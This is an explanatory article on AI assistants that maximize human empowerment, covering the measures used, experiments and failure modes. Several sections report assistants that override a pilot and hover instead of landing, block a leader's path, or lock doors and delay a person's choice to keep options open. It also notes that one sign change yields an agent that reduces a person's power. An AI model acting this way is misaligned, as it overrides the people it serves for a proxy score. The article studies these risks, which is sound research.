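# How AI systems that maximize human empowerment could go wrong

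## What does it mean for an AI to maximize human empowerment?

In AI research, empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later. *Empowerment*, a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, proposed the concept as an all-purpose motive for artificial creatures. An agent with no particular task should seek out situations in which it could do many different things. Later researchers suggested that an AI assistant could increase the influence of the person it serves instead of its own. Such an assistant is goal-agnostic, meaning that it works without estimating what that person wants. It tries to increase what the person can bring about, and the person decides how to use that influence.

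The rival approach is goal inference, in which the assistant estimates the person's goal from their behaviour and helps them reach it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compares the two approaches in a toy example where a robot operates four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers goals watches the person, wrongly concludes that they want door B, and opens that one. A robot that raises empowerment opens both B and C and lets the person choose. Opening A and D as well would add nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

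Counting open doors would therefore mislead the robot. Two doors are open in each case, but the person can get to one new place with C and D open and two with B and C open. Opening all four doors would double the count compared with B and C alone, yet leave the person no better off. A usable measure has to count the different results that this person can bring about.

### Why leave the goal out

An assistant that infers a person's goal usually starts with a list of candidate goals, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as the person acts. If the list contains only B and D but the person wants C, the person's actions can only shift probability between B and D. No evidence can raise the probability of C, because it started at zero. Inference can also fail when the right goal is on the list, if the assistant is wrong about how people pursue their goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026),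 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, add that people's goals change, and that behaviour often fits several goals equally well.

Part of the case for empowerment is that most goals are easier to reach with more control. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) begin *Empowerment*, a survey of the early work, with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they can decide this without working out how their lives might go with and without it. Being rich, healthy or free is attractive partly for the same reason.

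Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, give the intuition a mathematical form. They assume that the person's possible goals spread evenly over all states of the world, that the person picks better actions more often than worse ones, and that with unlimited time any state is within reach. For a long enough horizon (the number of steps ahead that the measure covers) they then derive

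√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where E is the person's empowerment, J the average reward the person obtains, β the consistency with which the person picks better actions, and e the constant 2.718. A high E thus guarantees a certain level of average success. But the average runs over all conceivable goals, evenly weighted, and an actual person has a few particular ones.

Du and colleagues also have a reason for ignoring goals that has little to do with uncertainty. A robot could help someone down a hallway full of heavy objects by carrying the person or by moving the objects aside. If it moves the objects, the person remains the one who acts. Du and colleagues do not claim that ignoring goals is always best, and in their own tests goal inference did better when the list of goals was short and correct.

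### Four ways to measure it

**Channel capacity** is the original measure. It treats the person's actions as a message and the later state of the world as what arrives at the other end of the line. If someone who saw only the later state could tell which actions the person had taken, those actions had influence. If a hundred different actions all end in the same result, they had none. Channel capacity is the most information the actions could carry into the future state, over every way of choosing actions:

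E(s) = max over p(a) of MI(A; S′), where MI(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here s is the present situation, A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state n steps later, and p(a) is a way of choosing among the possible sequences. H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. The first term, H(S′), is large when many different outcomes can occur. The second, H(S′ | A), is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did. Subtracting it from the first removes the uncertainty due to chance and gives the mutual information, MI.

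If chance plays no part in what happens, the second term is zero, and the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the person can reach. Someone who can reliably walk into any of eight rooms has a capacity of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and each additional bit would require twice as many rooms.

Suppose a switch has two positions, left and right, and does the opposite of what the person chose one time in ten. If the person uses both positions equally often, the outcomes are evenly split and H(S′) is 1 bit. Once the choice is known, the remaining uncertainty about the outcome is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The capacity is the difference, about 0.53 bits, so a ten percent error rate removes nearly half of the 1 bit that a reliable switch would provide.

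Because the formula takes a maximum, channel capacity measures what a person could do. Salge and colleagues stress that the way of choosing actions that attains the maximum need not resemble how the agent actually acts. For example, a person who can reach eight rooms but never leaves the kitchen still has 3 bits of empowerment.

**State counts and the variance proxy** are shortcuts. Computing a channel capacity is slow in all but small worlds, and an assistant that learns alongside a person has little time. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, used the fact that capacity without noise is only a count, and estimated it by sampling some of the possible action sequences. Du and colleagues did much the same in a small grid world. They simulated 1,000 paths and took the logarithm of the number of different end states:

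E(s) ≈ log₂ (number of distinct end states among the simulated paths)

In a continuous world, where a spacecraft can come to rest a millimetre further left, nearly every simulated path ends somewhere new and the count loses its meaning. There Du and colleagues replaced it with the spread of the end states:

E(s) ≈ variance of the end states over a handful of random simulated paths

They call this a proxy, a quantity one optimizes in place of what one wants. It assumes that random disturbances are small compared with the effects of actions and about the same size everywhere. The proxy also depends on distance. Two possible landing sites d metres apart have a variance of d²/4, so doubling the distance quadruples the score even though the pilot still has only two sites to choose from.

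**Effective empowerment**, the measure of Myers and colleagues, drops the maximum. It is the information that the person's actions carry into future states given how the person and the assistant actually behave:

E(π_H, π_R) = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ MI(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

The symbols π_H and π_R stand for the behaviour of the human and of the robot, aₜ for the person's action at step t, and s⁺ for a state picked at random from the future, with near states more likely than distant ones. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Summing over steps rewards the assistant for steering towards situations in which the person will have influence later on. Without the maximum, the assistant can estimate the quantity from behaviour it observes and doesn't have to simulate what a more versatile person might have done. But an option nobody uses adds nothing, so someone who always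 sets the switch to left scores zero, however well the other position works.

**Goal-attainment power** brings goals back in without asking which one the person has. Heitzig and Potham object that a channel capacity has no clear reading in terms of getting what one wants, and that it takes no account of human error. Their measure adds up, over many possible goals, how likely a fallible person is to reach each one. A goal g is any set of states that somebody might want the world to be in. The first step is the discounted chance of reaching it:

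C(s, g) = 1 if g already holds in s; otherwise γ × the expected value of C(s′, g) in the next state s′

If the world comes to an end without g, C is 0. The expectation assumes a person who is trying to reach g with ordinary human limitations. The second step combines the goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g

Heitzig and Potham (2025) derive this form from a list of axioms in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. One axiom requires that adding an unreachable goal doesn't change the score, and another that a person's power in two unconnected spheres of life adds up. The exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, and they argue for 2. It is meant to reward reliability, which they explain with coin tosses. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2. A person who can choose between two coin tosses has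 four possible outcomes, each with a chance of one half if the person picks that toss. With ζ = 1 the second person's sum would also be 2, and the two people would count as equally powerful. With ζ = 2 it falls to 1, so the person with the coin tosses has 0 bits of power and the person with the certain outcomes has 1 bit.

For a person who makes no mistakes the four measures often agree, and they part company once something is unreliable.

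| Measure | Eight reliable rooms | Two-way switch, wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 3 bits | 0.53 bits |
| State count | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Effective empowerment, for a single choice | 3 bits if the person uses all rooms equally often, 0 if always the same one | 0.53 bits with even use, 0.21 if the person chooses left nine times in ten |
| Goal-attainment power (ζ = 2, no discount, each outcome one goal) | 3 bits | 0.70 bits |

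The state count assigns the faulty switch a full bit because both outcomes occur, and it would assign the same to a switch that worked at random. The 0.21 figure depends on the person's habit. The outcome is left 82 percent of the time, so there are 0.68 bits of uncertainty about it, and subtracting the 0.47 bits due to the fault in the switch leaves 0.21. For goal-attainment power, the person can reach each position with probability 0.9, so the sum is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.70.

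The gap between the first measure and the last is wider when the person, rather than the machine as in that example, is at fault. Suppose a visitor to the eight rooms misreads the signs and reaches the intended room only half the time. The channel capacity stays at 3 bits, because the doors work perfectly and the visitor could in principle choose correctly. Goal-attainment power falls to log₂ (8 × 0.25) = 1 bit.

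### From a score to behaviour

A measure does nothing until a designer builds it into what the assistant optimizes. Du and colleagues train theirs by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, and they add empowerment to whatever else the machine should attend to:

reward = general reward + c × the person's empowerment

The general reward covers things like avoiding collisions, and the weight c sets how much empowerment counts relative to them. Myers and colleagues use their estimate of effective empowerment as the whole reward. Heitzig and Potham prefer soft maximization, in which the robot chooses higher-scoring actions more often but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one.

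They hold back because some actions will only seem empowering, either because the robot's model of the world is wrong or because the formula leaves out some aspect of power. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimizes it hard. Salge and colleagues introduce empowerment as a proxy for being prepared, which is itself a proxy for an organism's prospects of survival and reproduction.

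### The inputs every version needs

An assistant that makes no guess about goals still depends on choices that somebody has to make for it, such as which features of the world count as different outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right, which are different outcomes if the feel of the hand counts but not if only the visible page does. A companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, gives a numerical example. An agent on an open grid can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits wherever it stands. If the grid also contains a box that the agent can push, and the box's position counts, empowerment next to the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits. If the box's position doesn't count, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent can still push the box. *Multi-Agent Empowerment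 and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit in its formula, as a "sensor" that selects the components of the state an agent seeks to control. For a robot serving a person, whoever sets that sensor decides which parts of the person's life the robot takes into account.

The horizon is another such choice. On the open grid, the agent can reach 5 cells in one step and 13 in two. In a maze, a cell with low empowerment at one step may have high empowerment at ten, because the agent can then reach the corridor outside. Effective empowerment has no fixed cut-off, but its discount factor γ has a similar effect. The sampled future state is ten steps ahead on average when γ is 0.9, and a hundred when γ is 0.99. An assistant with a short horizon has no reason to protect an option that the person would need next year.

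The human model is the set of assumptions the assistant makes about what a person can do, knows and will choose. A robot that misjudged the person's size, for example, would count Door A as an option. In Du and colleagues' grid world, the assistant assumes that the person can step into any free neighbouring cell. Goal-attainment power requires a much more detailed model. The assistant must predict how people would behave for each goal they might have, including the effects of their bounded rationality, which means that they make mistakes and cannot examine every option. Effective empowerment replaces much of this modelling with observation, but the assistant must then be able to see the person's actions. Myers and colleagues list this requirement among the main limitations of their method.

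Finally, someone has to decide whose power the assistant measures, because the mathematics of a single score doesn't settle this. Most of the work so far assumes one person, while Heitzig and Potham combine the scores of everyone in the robot's model and give extra weight to those with the least power. Myers and colleagues note that a designer can easily apply their method to any chosen individual, and that changing one sign in the objective produces an agent that minimizes a person's empowerment.

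## What have empowerment-based assistants done in experiments?

Researchers have tested empowerment-based assistants in grid worlds, video games and a code editor. In most of these experiments, a program simulated the person being helped. Two experiments had human participants, with 20 people flying a simulated spacecraft in one and 18 writing short programs in the other.

### A person boxed in by blocks

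Du and colleagues began with a grid on which a simulated person walks straight towards a goal cell. Some cells hold blocks that are too heavy for the person to move. The assistant can push a block into any free neighbouring cell. It sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. In one set-up, the person starts at the centre with blocks on all four sides. In another, two blocks pen the person into a corner. The researchers ran 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

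For comparison, the experiment included an assistant that infers the person's goal. Its list of possible goals contained either every cell in the grid or only two cells, and the two-cell list sometimes left out the true goal.

| Assistant | Centre: success (steps) | Corner: success (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal among them | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% (3.30) | 92% (4.51) |
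| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
| Empowerment, by counting end states | 100% (4.80) | 100% (5.24) |
| Empowerment, by the variance proxy | 100% (6.71) | 99% (8.79) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (1.91) | 100% (4.10) |

Assistants that inferred the person's goal sometimes pushed a block onto it when they were unsure or mistaken about what it was. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence about the goal, so it never corrected itself. An assistant that raised empowerment would move the block away, so Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. However, a coarse measure of empowerment can also lead the assistant to block the goal, which caused the variance proxy's one failure in the corner.

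At the centre, the person needed nearly twice as many steps with the empowerment assistant, which ignores the goal, as with an assistant that inferred the goal from a short, correct list. However, the averages leave out failed trials, so the 2.27 steps for the long list describe only the half of the trials in which the person got out and reached the goal. The set-up also suits empowerment well, because someone with a block on every side needs a way out whatever the goal is. Du and colleagues highlighted these two starting positions because a trapped person needs help most.

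### The copilot that hovered

The second experiment used shared control, in which a person and an assistant steer the same machine. In the game Lunar Lander, a pilot fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags, which most people find very hard. The assistant, or copilot, passes on the pilot's command unless it rates that command clearly worse than its own best option. It can't see the flags, so its only clue to where they are is the pilot's last 20 commands.

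Du and colleagues trained two kinds of copilot. They rewarded both for landing at the flags, so neither was strictly goal-agnostic. They also gave one kind a bonus for empowerment, which they estimated with the variance proxy from ten random simulated flights. The comparison isolates the effect of adding this bonus to a reward that already favoured the pilot's goal.

The first tests used simulated pilots. One pilot took a wrong action 30 percent of the time. It landed successfully in 11.6 percent of games alone, 8.5 percent with the ordinary copilot and 30.7 percent with the empowerment copilot. Another pilot repeated its previous command 85 percent of the time. The empowerment copilot made no real difference for that pilot, which landed successfully 38.4 percent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 37.3 percent with the empowerment copilot.

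The 20 human participants played 25 practice games and then 50 with each copilot. To guard against learning effects, the experimenters varied the order of the copilots and didn't tell the players how they differed. Each copilot kept learning during play. On average, players landed successfully in 17 percent of games with the ordinary copilot and 33 percent with the empowerment copilot. A difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 such studies.

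The survey results are less clear. Participants rated seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One of seven comparisons may look significant by chance, so Du and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, multiplying each p-value by seven.

| Statement | With empowerment | Without | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
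| The copilot often overrode useful controls | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| The copilot provided too much assistance | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

Only the last difference, about ease, remains statistically significant after the correction. The difference in felt control favors the empowerment copilot, but in a study of 20 people it could be due to chance. Both copilots scored above the midpoint of 4 for overriding, so on average the players agreed that even the empowerment copilot often overrode useful commands. They also commented that it steadied the craft but left them less control over the side thrusters. When asked which copilot they preferred, players most often gave the empowerment copilot the top score of 7, but the average was 4.9 and opinions varied widely.

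The copilot's behavior depended on c, the weight on empowerment in its reward. Using the simulated pilots, Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. The empowerment bonus was a variance, so its size depended on the units of distance, and a small c could still give it a large influence. As they raised c, the copilot did more to keep the craft stable. When c was too high, it overrode the pilot and hovered without ever landing. A hovering craft has more empowerment than a landed one because it can still go to many places. The researchers could tell that 0.001 worked well and that endless hovering was a failure because they knew the pilots wanted to land.

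### The assistant that blocked the path

The horizon can determine the outcome, just as the weight does. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques trained assistants to help another program, the leader, by increasing its "choice". One version measures choice as the number of states the leader can reach in n steps. Another uses the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, given the leader's actual behaviour. If nothing else in the world is random, this entropy equals the information that the leader's actions provide about its future state. An assistant can estimate the entropy by watching the leader, without a simulator.

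One study tested an empowerment-based assistant on two small grids. On one, a door stays open only while the assistant stands on a switch, and the leader must pass through the door to reach an apple. With a long horizon and a high discount factor, the assistant went to the switch and stayed there. With a short horizon and a low discount factor, it did nothing useful.

On the other grid, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a dead-end corridor. The leader needs no help, and the assistant can only get in the way. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, the assistant stood at the corridor's entrance and kept the leader out, because cells in a dead end offer few options and so score low on choice. With a long horizon, it moved to a distant cell and left the path free. Over 12 steps, enough to cover the whole grid, the leader can reach the corridor from almost anywhere,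 and blocking it probably removes more choice than it preserves.

But a longer horizon does not always help. Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' older program on both grids with every horizon from 1 to 12. The assistant left the corridor free at horizons of 1 and 2 and blocked it from 3 upwards, including at 10, the program's original setting. It opened the door only at horizons from 2 to 5. Only at a horizon of 2 was it helpful on both grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the program reacts so erratically to the horizon because its score mixes the assistant's own freedom of movement with the leader's.

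Both grids are tiny, and each setting gave the same outcome in all ten runs. In these experiments, changing one number set by the designer could switch the assistant from helping to obstructing, and the safe range for that number differed between two methods based on nearly the same idea.

Results were better in larger games. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and an assistant that increased the leader's choice did about as well as one that received the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three such assistants protected the leader from its pursuers better than assistants trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute this to choice changing at every step, whereas the leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches the leader. In both games, they calculated the leader's choice directly from its decision rule,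 which no assistant could do with a real person.

Another experiment involved no movement in space. An assistant handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of whom wanted only two kinds. When it assigned the resources at random, 34 percent of the consumers' attempts failed. When it maximized their choice, 7 to 8 percent failed, depending on the version, compared with 8 percent for an assistant that knew their preferences.

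### More blocks, and a kitchen

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* addresses a problem of scale. Simulating random paths works on a small grid, but in a larger world the paths miss most of what could happen. Myers and colleagues train two predictors of the future instead. One of them knows the person's latest action and the other doesn't, and the assistant's reward compares them:

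reward = log₂ [P(future state | situation, person's action) / P(future state | situation)]

If knowing the person's action makes the state that later occurs four times as likely, the reward is 2 bits. If the action makes no difference, as when blocks surround the person, the reward is 0. The assistant has to plan ahead to collect this reward, and a version that maximized only the immediate reward did far worse.

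The first test used the grid from Du and colleagues, but with more blocks. With two blocks, the older and new methods ended up about equally good, though the older one learned faster. With more than two blocks, up to ten, the new method did much better, and the older one did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The second test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human play took the person's role. These are the average rewards in three kitchens:

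| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred rewards | Method of Du and colleagues | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment scored highest in each kitchen, but its lead over the other methods overstates how much it helps, because those methods often did no better than an assistant that moved at random. In the cramped room, an assistant that infers rewards scored well below the random one. Effective empowerment beat the random assistant by 21, 40 and 32 percent in the three kitchens.

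One episode in the ring-shaped kitchen shows how empowering someone can differ from getting the job done. One pot was nearly full and another was empty. The assistant waited until the simulated person put an onion into the empty pot, then added its own onion there too. Myers and colleagues interpret this as following the person's lead, since it increases the effect of what the person just did.

However, a program played the cook who took the lead. Myers and colleagues warn that real people may behave differently from simulated ones, and their assistant has to make its early mistakes while working with the person it is learning to help.

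### A coding assistant trained on text

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to a language model that suggests code. The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion and then types on. Developers often train such models on people's ratings, but Ellis and colleagues use only finished programs. Their method rests on an inequality:

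MI(next token; future text) ≤ H(next token)

A token is a word or part of one, and both sides are conditional on the text so far. If the next token is easy to guess, its entropy H is close to zero, so typing it adds almost no information about the finished program. A programmer who types such a token has almost no influence at that moment. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

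To produce a training example, the method cuts a program at a random point and has a language model estimate the probability of each token that follows. It keeps the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold, and the assistant learns to write that continuation and then stop. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5. The combined probability is 0.91 after three tokens and 0.46 after four. With a threshold of 0.80, roughly the one used in the simulated tests, the assistant learns to stop after the third token. The study with people used a threshold of 1/16, so the assistant would have learned to write the fourth token too.

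The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a token can be hard to guess and still matter little, as a variable name often does. The method therefore trains an assistant to finish predictable text, and how much this empowers anyone depends on how well a token's predictability indicates its influence. The method also still involves some inference, because the model is instructed to infer what the programmer wants to write next. The programs used for training were written by the language model Gemma 3, rather than by people, as attempts at 4,138 competition problems.

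In the simulated tests, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 problems, writing up to ten tokens at a time. Ellis and colleagues report that their method raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192 percent over an ordinary assistant fine-tuned on continuations of a fixed length. In their detailed results, only one combination of models comes close to that figure, with the success rate rising from 9.7 to 28.2 percent. In the other comparisons with fine-tuned assistants, the gains ranged from 31 to 184 percent.

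The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In the combination with the largest gain, the same assistant without any fine-tuning scored 17.0 percent, so ordinary fine-tuning had made it worse. The gain over the assistant without fine-tuning is 66 percent. In the least favourable combination, the method scored 21.8 percent, against 19.8 percent for an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens. That difference is about as large as the standard error of either score.

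Ellis and colleagues also measured effort. A correct program counts for less the more the programmer had to read and write:

value of a correct program = 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A program scores 0.90 if the simulated programmer read 500 tokens and wrote 100 to produce it. On this measure, the empowerment-based method came first in all six combinations of assistant and simulated programmer.

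The 18 participants each worked on one of two short Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was trained with the new method, and the other was the same language model without that training, limited to 20 tokens. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

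Participants accepted 8.1 percent of the empowerment assistant's suggestions and 6.2 percent of the other assistant's. The empowerment assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so people accepted fewer of them overall, roughly 17 compared with 21. After accepting a suggestion, people deleted an average of 9.6 characters with the empowerment assistant and 12.9 with the other. Its suggestions were about half as long, which may explain part of that difference. The results fit an assistant that interrupts less and makes fewer assumptions. Ellis and colleagues don't report how many participants solved their problem or how quickly. Those figures would be hard to interpret because everyone worked on the same problem three times in a row.

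### Success, speed and felt control

Success is the best-documented outcome, but the only evidence of it among real people comes from Lunar Lander. The evidence on speed comes from simulations and is mixed. Simulated people on the grid took longer to reach their goals, while simulated programmers read and wrote less, if that counts as speed. Only the 20 Lunar Lander pilots answered a question about how much control they had. The human programmers rated relevance, deletions and enjoyment.

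None of these experiments followed users for longer than one session of play or programming. Neither study with real people reports testing them later without the assistant, so it is unclear whether they learned from it or came to depend on it. The experiments also did not test whether people's goals change when an assistant gives them more options. Most include no one besides the person being helped, though *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds a bystander to similar grids.

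The researchers also set the human participants' goals, asking them to land between two flags or to pass a set of test cases. The main argument for empowerment concerns people whose goals are unknown, changeable or hard to list, but no one in these studies was free to choose what to pursue.

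## When does keeping options open stop people from reaching their goals?

Reaching a goal often uses up options. Someone who spends their savings on a house, for example, can't spend them on anything else. An assistant that maximizes empowerment might therefore keep people's options open by stopping them from reaching their goals. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues say this may be the main risk of maximizing empowerment. In their example, a family that decides to have a child will have far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but they wouldn't want an assistant to stop them from having the child.

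Suppose the family could visit 32 places without a child and 8 with one. While they are undecided, they could still end up in any of the 32 places as a couple or any of the 8 as parents, which makes 40 outcomes, or 5.3 bits of empowerment. Once the child is born, 8 outcomes remain, or 3 bits. If they rule out children for good, 32 remain, or 5 bits. Either decision lowers their empowerment, so it is highest while they remain undecided.

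The same holds for irreversible choices in general. If chance plays no part and the horizon is long enough to cover everything that could happen, people's own steps can reduce the outcomes they can reach but never add to them, because anything they can reach after a step was already reachable before it. An assistant can add outcomes, for example by unlocking a door. With a limited horizon, people can also raise their own empowerment score by bringing distant outcomes within range, as they do when they learn to drive. Many goals prepare people for later ones in this way, and an assistant that maximizes empowerment would help with them. The conflict arises when people stop preparing and do what they were preparing for.

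### Eight rooms and a closed door

Suppose a person stands in a hall with eight rooms and wants to spend the next ten steps in one of them with the door closed. Measured one step ahead, the person has 3 bits of empowerment in the hall and 0 bits in the closed room. Reaching the room is worth 1. The assistant controls the doors and, as in the formula of Du and colleagues, adds c times the person's empowerment to its reward at every step. Over the ten steps, its two choices earn:

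let the person in: 1 + c × 10 × 0 = 1

keep the person in the hall: 0 + c × 10 × 3 = 30c

The assistant prefers to keep the person in the hall once c exceeds 1/30. In general, the threshold is the value of the goal divided by the total bits the person gives up for it. Either a stay of twenty steps or a hall with 64 rooms, where the person has 6 bits, would halve the threshold to 1/60. The assistant therefore holds people back at a lower c when they have more options. If the person instead gained 0.1 from every step spent in the room, the threshold would stay at 1/30 however long the visit, because the goal's value and the bits given up would grow in proportion.

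This calculation assumes a favourable case, in which the assistant's reward includes the person's goal. Without that term, a fully goal-agnostic assistant would keep the person in the hall for any positive c. The copilots in Lunar Lander were rewarded for landing, but they still hovered when the weight on empowerment was too high. An estimate of the person's goal could supply the missing term, but the assistant would then depend on inferring goals again.

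### An assistant that counts its own blocking

The hall scores 3 bits only if nobody interferes. To keep the person there, the assistant has to lock all eight doors, so the person can't reach any room. If the measure includes the assistant's own future behaviour, a hall with permanently locked doors allows only one outcome and scores 0 bits. The assistant then gets 0 for blocking the person and 1 for letting them in, whatever the value of c.

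Effective empowerment and the goal-attainment power of Heitzig and Potham both include that behaviour. An assistant that used either measure and correctly predicted its own behaviour would gain nothing by locking the doors permanently.

The assistant might still gain from delaying the person's choice. Suppose it calculates channel capacity over a horizon of five steps and takes the locked doors into account. It can lock the doors for four steps and score 3 bits at each, because the person can still choose a room on the fifth. If the assistant discounts the future by 1 percent per step, postponing a reward of 1 by one step loses 0.01, while the extra step in the hall adds 3c. Waiting therefore raises the total score once the weight c exceeds 1/300, a tenth of the weight that made permanent blocking attractive before. Without a discount, any positive weight is enough. Delaying by more than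 four steps adds nothing further, because the choice is initially beyond the horizon and those extra steps score 0.

An assistant that makes a new plan at every step could make this delay permanent. At each step it could plan to open the doors four steps later, count 3 bits, and then make the same plan again. The doors would never open, and every score would depend on the false prediction that the assistant will open them. Learning from observed behaviour offers some protection, because the records would eventually show that the person never gets into a room.

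In this example, an AI system that maximizes effective empowerment has no reason to impose even the short delay. Effective empowerment measures the influence of the person's present action, and while the doors are locked that action changes nothing. The score is above zero only when the person chooses a room, and it is higher if the choice has lasting effects. With γ = 0.9, a randomly sampled future state falls within the next ten steps with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. If the person uses all the rooms equally often and afterwards returns to the hall for good, choosing a room for ten steps is worth 0.65 × 3 = 1.95 bits, while choosing one for a single step is worth 0.3 bits.

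But if the person always wants the same room, the score is 0 whether the doors are open or locked, so the assistant has no reason to open them. The family's problem also remains. A couple without children can choose a destination every year, and each choice adds to the total. Myers and colleagues raised the example as a risk of their own method.

### Asking for confirmation

Delay can also help a person. If someone might have misspoken when giving an order and nobody can undo the result, a careful assistant asks before acting. Heitzig and Potham calculate how often a robot that maximized goal-attainment power would ask.

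In their example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B. Before the person says anything, the robot chooses a number k and binds itself to act once the person has given an order and confirmed it k − 1 times. Each command takes one step. If the person fails to confirm, a new round begins. The person gives the wrong command with probability ε at each step, so a round can end in three ways. All k commands are right with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, and the robot does what the person wanted. All k are wrong with probability εᵏ, and it does the opposite. Otherwise the commands disagree, which happens with probability q = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ, and the person has to start again. Adding up the possible rounds gives the discounted chance of getting the right action:

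C = γᵏ (1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ q)

With an error rate of 10 percent and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives these results, where the last column combines the two goals with ζ = 2:

| Commands, first order included | Chance of the right action | Average steps | C | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
| 2 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
| 3 | 99.9% | 4.1 | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |
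| 4 | 99.98% | 6.1 | 0.941 | 0.82 bits |

Two commands are best, so the robot asks for confirmation once. Requiring a third would prevent about one more error in a hundred, but the person would wait nearly two steps longer on average. When the discount factor γ is close to 1, the best number of commands is roughly ln(1 − γ) / ln ε. A more patient person, with γ = 0.999, would therefore be asked twice. More errors lead to more questions only up to a point, because an error-prone person also often fails to confirm a correct order.

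The robot eventually stops asking, because if it never carried out the person's orders, the person could reach neither goal and would have no power over the outcome. A robot that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because that measure doesn't account for human error. Heitzig and Potham expect that a robot using Myers and colleagues' discounted measure would obey at once.

The result depends on several assumptions. There is one person with two possible goals, and the chance of error is the same at every step, whatever the person said before. The robot's commitment is binding, so it can't add another question at the last moment. Heitzig and Potham also assume that the robot values only the power the person has at the moment of choosing.

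That last assumption removes the motive for delay that causes trouble in the hall. Heitzig and Potham point out that when an action is irreversible, waiting lets the person keep the power to decide for longer. Once the robot has done A, B is no longer possible, and the person's score for these two goals falls from 0.89 bits to 0. A robot that also valued the person's later power could therefore have a reason to ask more often than accuracy requires. Heitzig and Potham argue informally that it would still obey in the end, but the figure of two commands reflects only the benefit of catching errors and the loss from waiting.

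### Would a longer horizon remove the conflict?

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, defends human empowerment as an aim for advanced AI. The essay argues that because more control helps with almost any long-term goal, an AI could serve people well without a detailed model of their values. A reader replied that the hovering copilot revealed a general flaw. People sometimes want to commit to a decision at the expense of their options, so the reader thought empowerment wasn't safe to maximize, even if carefully defined.

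The essay's author replied that the game was too short to show this. Hovering maximizes empowerment only over the next few moments. If the craft had limited fuel, a crash killed the pilot, and a safe landing let the pilot live for years, landing would maximize empowerment. The author also attributed the hovering to tuning, since the copilot had helped at other weights.

Hovering can have causes other than empowerment. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) tested a different kind of copilot, with no empowerment bonus, in the same game with eight people. It kept the craft in the air until time ran out in 13.8 percent of trials, which never happened when people flew alone, though it also raised their rate of successful landings from 14 to 68 percent. But the hovering that Du and colleagues saw depended on the weight given to empowerment, which links that failure to the objective. Tuning that weight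 can prevent hovering if the designer knows roughly what the goal is worth. In the hall, the limit of 1/30 came from setting the goal's value at 1.

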